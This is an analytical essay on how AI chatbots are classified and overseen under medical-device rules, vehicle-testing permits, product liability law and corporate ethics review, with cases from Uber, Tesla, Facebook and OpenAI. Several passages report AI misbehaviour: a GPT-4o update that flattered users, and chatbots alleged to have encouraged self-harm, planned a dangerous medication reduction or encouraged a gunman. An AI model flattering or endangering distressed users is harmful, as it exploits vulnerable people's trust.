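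A wellness label counts for less if the product behaves like a medical one. In a passage mainly about sensors, the FDA explains that a product isn't a wellness product if its advertising, interface or functionality includes diagnostic thresholds or treatment guidance. A wellness product may suggest that a user see a professional, but it may not name a disease or call a reading abnormal. These limits are hard to apply to a chatbot because it composes new sentences for every user. A company could sell a chatbot purely for stress relief and later find that the chatbot has been telling users they have severe depression.

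### Advice for doctors and advice for patients

Software that advises clinicians isn't a device if it meets four criteria, which NIH lists:

1. Its maker doesn't intend it to analyze medical images or signals from medical instruments.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
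4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

The last criterion is hard to apply to language models. A chatbot can nearly always give a reason for its recommendation, but it may have reached the recommendation another way. A doctor can still check the reason against the guidelines, which may be enough to meet the criterion.

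Software that gives patients or their caregivers the same kind of advice is generally a device, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers. The same chatbot could therefore be classified differently depending on whom it advises.

| How the company offers the chatbot | Likely status |
|---|---|
| To adults, for relaxation and stress | Wellness software, not a device |
| To psychiatrists, to suggest treatments from notes and guidelines, with reasons they can check | Decision support, not a device |
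| To patients, to suggest the same treatments | Probably a device |
| To adults, to treat an anxiety disorder | A device |

### When a test is a clinical investigation

The FDA's rules for research on people apply no matter who funds the research. For devices, the FDA defines an investigation as research on one or more people to determine whether a device is safe or effective. Unlike the Common Rule's definition of research, this one doesn't depend on generalizable knowledge, so it covers a company that tests its own depression app on people only to find out whether the app works.

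If the device poses a significant risk to participants, the company needs approval from both the FDA and an IRB before it starts the study. Otherwise, the IRB's approval is normally enough, but the board must agree with the company that the risk is not significant. *Human Subjects Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*, UMass Lowell's guide for its researchers, warns them not to justify that conclusion simply by calling a study "minimal risk", which is the Common Rule's term.

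One exemption from these device rules covers consumer-preference tests and tests of a modification, as long as they don't put people at risk and their purpose isn't to determine safety or effectiveness. Many A/B tests would fit. The maker of a depression app could probably use the exemption to compare two screen layouts, but not to test which of two ways of talking to users reduces their symptoms.

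Researchers can't avoid the rules by choosing a milder name. If the study plan or the app's screens show that the researchers are evaluating a medical use, UMass Lowell considers it insufficient to label the software "wellness", "feasibility" or "research only", or to point out that a student wrote it and nobody plans to sell it. A study of whether healthy adults get consistent scores on a smartphone test may be only a technical check, but an app that tells people they probably have symptoms after a seizure is much more likely to be a device.

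### A companion that people use as a therapist

Suppose the company sells its warmer chatbot as a companion for lonely adults. Its advertisements never mention illness, and a notice tells users that the chatbot is not a therapist. But many users talk to it about their depression every night and follow its advice.

The company could argue that it intends only to offer companionship and can't control what people bring up. That argument would be fairly convincing if the product's design matched the notice, but much less so if the app offered a "therapist" character, scored users' answers to a depression questionnaire, or was advertised to people searching for treatment. The company's knowledge of how people use the chatbot may also be evidence of its intent, but it seems weak by itself, because every maker of a general chatbot knows that people ask it about their health.

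The two-week experiment could change the answer, depending on what it measures. The company is probably still studying a wellness product if it compares ordinary mood ratings. But if its data scientists add a clinical questionnaire to find out whether warmth relieves depression, they are testing a treatment, and the company has probably begun a clinical investigation. It would then need an IRB's approval, even though users would receive the same two versions of the chatbot.

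### Uber's cars that were "self-driving" but not "autonomous"

On 14 December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, and Uber didn't have one. Each car had a person in the driver's seat who could take over, and an engineer beside them.

The statute defined autonomous technology as technology that can drive a car "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Uber's head of self-driving technology argued that the company's cars didn't meet this definition because somebody had to monitor them at all times. He compared the cars to Tesla's Autopilot, which needed no permit because the law excluded driver-assistance systems.

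The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already rejected this reading. Its chief counsel wrote to Uber on the day of the launch, in a letter that appears in Etopia News' *DMV chief counsel warns Uber about operating self-driving cars* (2016). He quoted Uber's announcement, which promised to "continue to improve our technology through real-world operations", and concluded that Uber was clearly testing. He told the company to stop until it had a permit and threatened to go to court.

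Uber refused to get a permit, although 20 other companies had obtained them, according to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016). A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars because they were not properly marked as test vehicles. Uber then took the cars off the city's streets, KQED reported, so no court had to interpret the definition.

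In *Uber must follow California's laws* (Robohub, 2016), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith found Uber's argument plausible as a reading of the text but untenable in context. Companies test self-driving cars to find out whether they can drive without supervision, and the statute required a person to monitor them during testing. If that person's presence exempted a car from the law, no test car would need a permit. Smith's argument is convincing, though Uber was right that the legislature had defined the finished technology and then applied the definition to unfinished cars.

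The DMV later fixed the wording with a new definition of a test vehicle that includes cars a human must continuously supervise (California DMV, 2018). Under the regulations in the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), having an employee on board to monitor the car doesn't change its status.

### Tesla's "beta" and its "Full Self-Driving"

The revised rules still exclude driver assistance. They use the automation scale published by SAE, an engineering society, and cover only cars capable of Level 3 or above, where the system does the driving in at least some conditions. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver must pay attention throughout.

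Tesla began giving selected customers a "beta" of its Full Self-Driving software in 2020 and told the DMV that the software was only Level 2. The DMV's rules define "testing" as operation by the manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees to assess the technology. A customer using the beta on the way to work would not normally meet that definition. The "beta" label meant that the software was unfinished, but it didn't make customers' driving a test that needed a permit.

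In 2016, Smith wrote that Uber and Tesla both collected data from supervised cars to develop more automation, but that Uber's cars were on the road for that purpose, while Tesla's were mainly taking people where they wanted to go. He also noted that Uber called its cars self-driving and Tesla didn't, a distinction that became harder to defend as Tesla promoted a product called Full Self-Driving. Smith thought the testing rules were meant for cars whose developers were aiming for automated driving. By that standard, Tesla's beta looks more like Uber's trial than its Level 2 classification suggests.

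The DMV challenged Tesla's product names under a different rule, against misleading advertising, and accused the company of presenting its cars as though they could drive themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years and had implicitly approved them. It also claimed that the case violated its right to free speech.

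An administrative law judge ruled against Tesla in November 2025 and proposed suspending its licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that the department had adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. The department would not suspend the manufacturing license, and it gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer license for a month. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla avoided suspension by no longer using the word in its California marketing. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

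Tesla then sued to overturn the ruling. It argued that the DMV had no evidence of actual confusion, because customers can't buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). In a separate case, customers who had paid for the software accused Tesla of misleading them about what their cars could do. A federal appeals court ruled in October 2026 that they could not sue as a class, because too much depended on what each buyer had seen. The court did not decide whether Tesla's claims about the technology were false (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026).

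Tesla described its technology to the regulator in modest terms, which kept the company outside the testing rules. It nearly lost a license because it described the technology more ambitiously to customers.

### "Beta" under Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the Product Liability Directive, determines when people can claim compensation for harm from defective products. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this date from 9 December.

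Under the directive, injured people have to prove that a product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the company was careless. Software that a company supplies commercially counts as a product, even if it is free. The directive has no exception for a beta or a research preview. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person.

The label could still affect whether the product is defective. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider how the company presented it. Someone who installs a beta might reasonably expect crashes and lost settings, but would be unlikely to expect it to encourage self-harm. Courts must also consider foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users, so the word "beta" would do little to protect a company from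 liability if it offered an unfinished chatbot to vulnerable people.

Under the directive, a manufacturer isn't liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This defense should protect a company testing a prototype that never leaves the laboratory. But a public trial would often count as putting the product into service, because the term includes a product's first commercial use in the EU, even without a sale.

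A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Calling a product "beta" doesn't help establish this defence, and may suggest that the company expected problems. A company can't escape liability by blaming the defect on a later software update if it still controls the software.

Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists, so a user in the control group of an A/B test can't win compensation just by showing that the other group had a safer chatbot. The test results might still help the user show that the old version was unsafe, and a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible.

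Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, for harm such as injury, medically recognized psychological damage and the loss of personal data files. A company in Hugging Face's position couldn't claim for a break-in by someone else's AI. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have revived the debate, including about harm during testing. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back. One Green member drew a comparison with a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which nobody would call innovative.

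### Disclaimers in American chatbot lawsuits

In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law. In most states, a seller can't use a contract to escape strict liability when a defective product physically injures a consumer. A clear warning can help the seller show that the product was reasonably safe, but "beta" is a weak warning because users can't tell from it what might go wrong. Even specific warnings may not be enough. Tesla told drivers to pay attention but was still held partly liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, in a $243 million judgment.

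In an early chatbot case, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose app reminded users that everything its characters said was made up. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product-liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how much the reminder mattered.

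The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI, and similar suits followed. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) counts seven more plaintiffs in the following months, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits in October 2026. In the Raine case, OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, which required parental consent for minors and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. That defense relies on the terms the user agreed to rather than on the "research preview" label ChatGPT had at its launch in 2022.

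In another suit from October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. They argue that ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If a court accepts this argument, OpenAI's stated intended use will matter less than what the chatbot did.

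Terms and labels protect a company least against claims by people who never used the product. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. That argument would be the same whether ChatGPT was a beta or a finished product.

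## Should oversight follow the purpose of an activity or its risk?

Ethics review under the Common Rule depends on whether the people who planned a project wanted generalizable knowledge. A university that tries a new chatbot personality on 1,000 people to learn about loneliness may need a board's approval. A company that gives the same personality to all its users because an executive likes it wouldn't need approval, even if the Common Rule covered the company. By contrast, a person injured by a defective chatbot can claim compensation whether or not the company was running a study.

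### The argument from equal risk

Critics of this arrangement argue roughly as follows:

1. People who face similar risks deserve similar protection.
2. An intervention carries the same risk whatever the people behind it hope to achieve.
3. So ethics review should depend on how risky an intervention is, not on whether anyone wants to learn from it.

In medicine, a group of bioethicists argued in a 2013 special report of the Hastings Center and the Association of American Medical Colleges that the Belmont Report's distinction between research and practice protects the wrong patients. They wanted hospitals to learn continuously from the care they give, which fits badly with that distinction. They said it overprotects patients in harmless studies, such as an analysis of records that changes nobody's treatment, and underprotects patients whose doctors use unproven treatments without studying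 them.

For example, roughly 40,000 women with breast cancer received high-dose chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant while the evidence for this treatment was weak. Only about 1,000 women took part in the clinical trial, which eventually showed that the treatment was no better than standard care and caused substantial illness. A review board protected the women in the trial but not the others, who faced much the same dangers.

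Purpose can affect risk, though. A researcher may order extra blood tests, or keep a patient on an assigned drug when an ordinary doctor would have switched. The bioethicists replied that ordinary care also includes needless tests, that insurers and hospital rules limit doctors' choices too, and that patients in trials seem to do about as well as other patients. A simpler reply is that extra tests and rigid assignments are themselves risks, which a reviewer can count without considering the activity's purpose.

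The claim that similar risks deserve similar protection is harder to defend, because consent matters as well as risk. Someone tricked into a harmless operation has a complaint, while someone who knowingly agrees to a dangerous one may not. Similar protection also needn't mean the same procedure. Patients can rely on medical licensing and malpractice law, and if these worked well, a review board might add little. Chatbot users have product-safety law, but it probably won't help someone a chatbot has made slightly lonelier.

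### Why research might deserve special rules

In reply to the special report, Brody and Miller's *The Research-Clinical Practice Distinction, Learning Health Systems, and Relationships* argues that hospitals can learn from their patients' care without giving up the distinction between research and treatment. Bioethics Today's *Rethinking the Belmont Report* warns that under a new definition, some activities that now count as research would no longer have to meet the same ethical standards.

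One reason for special rules on research is that its subjects bear risks for other people's benefit. A doctor is supposed to act for the patient, whereas a researcher exposes participants to risk partly to help future patients. This is a good reason to be stricter with research in medicine, but it doesn't carry over well to technology companies. A company that makes its chatbot warmer so that people will use it for longer also exposes its users to risk partly for the benefit of others. Here the others are shareholders, which is arguably worse than exposing people to risk for science.

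Researchers' aims can also conflict with participants' interests. A scientist who needs four weeks of data has a reason to hope that a distressed participant won't quit. Patients often miss this conflict because they mistake research for treatment, an error known as the therapeutic misconception. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, adds that companies have commercial interests and far more money and legal expertise than participants. A participant who has signed a confidentiality agreement may be afraid to report harm even if the agreement allows it. But a company has much the same conflict of interest when it launches a product.

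The need to protect trust in science is more specific to research. Scientists depend on volunteers, and one team's scandal can make people less willing to help other teams. The first US regulations, in 1974, followed public anger over studies such as the one at Tuskegee, whose subjects believed they were patients. Trust can justify extra care even when a study is nearly harmless, but it is a weaker reason to review a company's secret tests, which can do little damage to science's reputation unless they become public. A rule based only on trust would therefore place the greatest burden on companies that publish.

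These are good reasons to keep reviewing research, but they don't justify leaving a risky launch without review. The argument from equal risk is therefore a better argument for extending oversight to such launches than for removing it from research.

### How companies review their own studies

The Common Rule rarely covers companies, so they can decide for themselves what needs review. *Research at Facebook*, by the company's chief technology officer, Schroepfer, announced new rules in October 2014, after the backlash against Facebook's study of emotional contagion. The rules covered internal work as well as research that Facebook might publish. A project needed enhanced review if it focused on a particular group, such as people of a certain age, or on deeply personal matters such as emotions.

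Projects with academic partners also needed further review. This could help prevent what the legal scholar James Grimmelmann calls "IRB laundering", which Polonioli and colleagues describe as academics avoiding ethics review by working with a company.

*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes how the process worked two years later. Employees had to submit any research proposal to a research lead, an expert in the field who was trained in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve a routine product test, such as a change to a button's color, but sent sensitive projects to a group of five experts. These projects could begin only when the whole group agreed that the benefits to Facebook, its users and society were clear and that the possible harms had been addressed. According to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You*, a suicide prevention program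 was one project that needed this fuller review.

On paper, this review covered more than the Common Rule. The warmer-chatbot experiment would have gone to the five experts because it deals with people's moods, even if the company never meant to publish anything. But all five were Facebook employees, and the company declined to name them, according to the Benton Institute. They could count benefits to Facebook in a project's favor, and they saw a project only if the research lead sent it to them. A feature that Facebook launched without studying it would have had a privacy review but apparently not a review by these experts.

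A blog post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2014) argued that outsiders couldn't judge Facebook's original panel without knowing who sat on it and when it would waive consent. More review isn't always better, because ethics committees sometimes approve bad studies and block good ones.

Microsoft uses a narrower trigger for ethics review. The stated scope of Microsoft Research's program is "academic research", so it seems to leave out ordinary product tests. This is close to the Common Rule's approach, with "academic" in place of "generalizable". The program has existed since 2013, and its IRB has been on the US government's register since 2017. *Disrupting IRB* (Tsai, 2015) describes a submission system designed for people who do research on the web.

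Google DeepMind has a Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, which reviews even small studies. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) reports a pilot in which 30 of the company's own staff tried a chatbot with adjustable content filters. The committee gave the pilot a favorable opinion, and every participant gave informed consent. Even a study with 30 volunteers can warrant review because, as McKee points out, employees can feel pressure to join a study run by their own company.

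The company also studied something close to the warmer chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations with some participants, used survey answers from others, and had no personal information about the rest. In a pilot, the researchers noticed the model making conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions to prevent this. An internal ethics board approved the study. Afterwards, the researchers told participants which version they had used and offered to delete their data.

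McKee's standard for independent review is stricter than most companies' arrangements. McKee says the reviewers should include scientists, community representatives and people who know research ethics, and that none of them should belong to the research team or profit from the results. Employees who own shares in the company would have trouble meeting the condition on profit. Still, any review is more than most papers in the field report. In an automated analysis of papers from two AI conferences between 2021 and 2023, McKee found that only about 26% of those with human participants reported independent ethics review.

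### OpenAI's two studies of emotional well-being

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on whether ChatGPT affects people's emotional well-being.

One was a randomized trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They divided participants into nine groups by combining three formats (an engaging voice, a neutral voice or text only) with three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or no set topic). An outside review board, WCG, approved the trial. Participants gave explicit consent and received $100 for finishing.

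By the end, participants were on average less lonely but socialized less with other people. Those who used ChatGPT the most were lonelier and socialized less than the others. Participants chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness.

For the other study, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations by ordinary users to look for signs such as loneliness and emotional dependence. No employee read the conversations, and the system kept only the resulting categories. It linked these to internal user identifiers so that OpenAI could follow about 6,000 heavy users over time. The company also surveyed more than 4,000 users who chose to answer. A small number of users accounted for much of the emotional conversation.

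OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint announcement with MIT, describes the trial as IRB-approved. It defends the analysis of conversations by stating that automation protected users' privacy.

Both studies were meant to produce general knowledge, so purpose can't explain why participants in the trial gave explicit consent and the people whose conversations OpenAI analyzed apparently did not. The difference is that the trial changed the chatbot people used, while the analysis looked at conversations they had already had. That distinction is sensible, but an analysis can also carry risk. A record that a particular account shows signs of dependence is sensitive, even if no human has read the chats behind it.

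Phang and colleagues write that ChatGPT users should know about any experiment relating to emotional well-being and should opt in to it. OpenAI announced the study's results in March 2025. The next month it tested and released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, and its ordinary A/B tests didn't ask users to opt in. The company could say this was consistent with the principle because the tests measured which version people preferred, not their well-being. But on that reading, what looks like a rule about risk depends on purpose, because it protects people only when the experimenters are studying well-being, and not when a test may affect it by accident.

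The table compares the four organizations.

| Organization | What goes to review | Who decides | Are unpublished product tests included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook in 2016 | All proposed research, with sensitive projects going to five experts | The research lead | Yes, but the lead can approve routine ones alone |
| Microsoft Research | Academic research | Unclear | Apparently not |
| Google DeepMind | Studies with participants, including a small staff pilot | Unclear | Unclear |
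| OpenAI | The 2025 trial, by an outside board | OpenAI and MIT, which applied jointly | Apparently not; the GPT-4o update had only the company's own release checks |

Published studies can't settle the unclear entries, because a test that a company never publishes has no ethics statement for outsiders to read.

### Consumer review boards

The legal scholar Ryan Calo has proposed that companies set up "consumer subject review boards", modeled on IRBs, to examine how the companies study and influence their customers. In *Beyond IRBs*, Gray (2015) reports a speech in which Calo discussed how to give companies incentives to cooperate and how to learn from criticisms of traditional boards.

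Such a board would take up some staff time and cause some delay. It would probably have questioned Facebook's emotion study, and it would surely have asked OkCupid why it needed to lie to people about their matches. It might have missed the GPT-4o update if OpenAI had sent it studies but not releases. A board that the company appoints and pays may also find it hard to refuse a profitable test.

People would argue over who counts as a "consumer". The members of r/changemyview weren't customers of the University of Zurich, and the programmer who received an AI agent's unwanted thank-you email wasn't a customer of the nonprofit that ran the agent. A board that protects only a company's customers would have no reason to consider them.

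Polonioli and colleagues describe a different proposal, from Benbunan-Fich, for an independent user advocacy board that would educate people and receive complaints about unethical experiments. The board's independence is an advantage, and it wouldn't delay harmless tests, but users rarely complain about a test they don't know they are in.

### Review in stages

Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, propose matching review to a project's maturity and its potential effect on people. They argue that ordinary boards struggle with AI because developers keep going back to earlier steps, and because much of the risk falls on people outside the study. TechInHSR's *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026) sets out three stages:

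1. **Development.** The AI looks for patterns in human data.
2. **Validation.** Researchers compare its output with what actually happened to people, but the output doesn't influence any decisions.
3. **Real-world use.** The AI operates in a live setting and affects people.

Suppose a hospital wants a model that detects depression from patients' messages. While developers train it on old messages, the review board would mostly ask about privacy. If the model then makes predictions that no doctor sees, the board would ask whether the researchers are testing it on the right patients. Once doctors can see the predictions, the board would ask what happens to someone the model wrongly labels healthy.

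The staged approach should save time early on, because the board doesn't have to settle every question about eventual use before anyone trains a model. But researchers have to return to the board as the project advances, and TechInHSR acknowledges that many boards lack the AI knowledge they need. Staged review would have been useful at the Royal Free, where a reviewer could have asked why DeepMind needed 1.6 million patients' records just to check that an app worked.

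The stages fit a consumer chatbot less well. The warmer chatbot is in real-world use, but its users' chats are also training data for its successor, so the company is at both the first and third stages. "Real-world use" would become the disputed term, as "deploy" already is in California. A more basic limitation is that the framework covers only the review of human subjects research. A company that says it isn't doing research never reaches the first stage, so the framework can improve the review but doesn't change who has to undergo it.

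### Duties that depend on risk

A more radical reform would ignore whether an activity counts as research. A law could require an independent check before a company makes any change that poses more than a minimal risk to people, whether the company calls it a test, an update or a launch. The EU's AI Act already does something similar for its list of high-risk uses, but a list can omit new dangers, and this one doesn't include a chatbot that flatters people in distress.

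The table shows how purpose and risk would sort some familiar cases.

| Activity | Review if purpose decides? | Review if risk decides? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's test of shades of blue | No | No |
| Google DeepMind's pilot with 30 staff | Yes | Probably only a quick check |
| OpenAI's analysis of 3 million conversations | Yes | Depends on how well it protects privacy |
| Facebook's emotion study | Yes | Arguable |
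| GPT-4o update for all users | No | Yes, if someone recognizes the risk |

Facebook's study is a difficult case for risk-based oversight. Its measured effects were tiny, so a reviewer might have classified it as minimal risk and approved it. But many critics objected that Facebook had not asked users for their consent, and that objection would stand even if the study had harmed no one. A risk-based rule would therefore also need to require review for deception or missing consent, or it would drop a protection that research ethics now provides.

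The GPT-4o update is better evidence for the reform, because a risk-based rule could have covered its release to hundreds of millions of people. But someone would still have had to see the danger in advance. A duty to investigate credible warnings, such as the expert testers' doubts, might have helped.

Requiring approval could be a heavy burden because companies change their products constantly. Some changes are also urgent. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of its chatbot, it changed the product for the same huge number of people, and waiting for approval would have prolonged the harm. The law would need an exception for emergencies, and companies would then argue over what counts as one.

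People would argue even more about what counts as "minimal risk" than about an activity's purpose. The company would normally make the first assessment of both, so a product manager who can describe a study as "quality improvement" can also describe a sensitive change as "minor". The advantage of risk is that an outsider can check the description against what happened to users, whereas it is difficult to prove what a team hoped to learn.

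### Would more review stop companies from testing?

A common objection is that companies would run fewer tests or publish less if they had to submit everything for review. There is some evidence for this in medicine. Ruth Faden, one of the bioethicists who made the argument from equal risk, said in Relias Media's *Call to revamp ethical framework on human research* that hospital staff may choose weaker study designs so their projects don't look like research. They also don't share what they learn, so other hospitals have to repeat the work. Overworked review boards, in turn, spend time on harmless projects that they could have spent on dangerous ones.

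A technology company could respond in the same way. If an A/B test needs approval and a launch doesn't, the company can skip the test and give the new version to everyone. Its users would face more risk, and nobody would learn which version was better. If publication triggers review, the company can keep the results to itself.

This is a strong objection to reviewing only tests or only published work. It is weaker against a rule that treats tests and launches alike, because a company couldn't avoid review by skipping the test. A small trial might even be easier to get approved, since it exposes fewer people and the company can stop it early. But a board that has to review every change, including thousands of changes to button colors, will have little attention left for the one test that involves suicidal users, so most changes should need only a quick check, as at Facebook.

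Specialized outside boards could reduce the delay. The Institute for Progress, writing about clinical trials, notes that a board at one institution may see a certain kind of complex trial once a year, while an independent board that reviews hundreds learns the common problems and works faster. It wants academic researchers to be free to choose among accredited boards. The same arrangement could suit AI companies that run many similar experiments, but a company may choose a lenient board.
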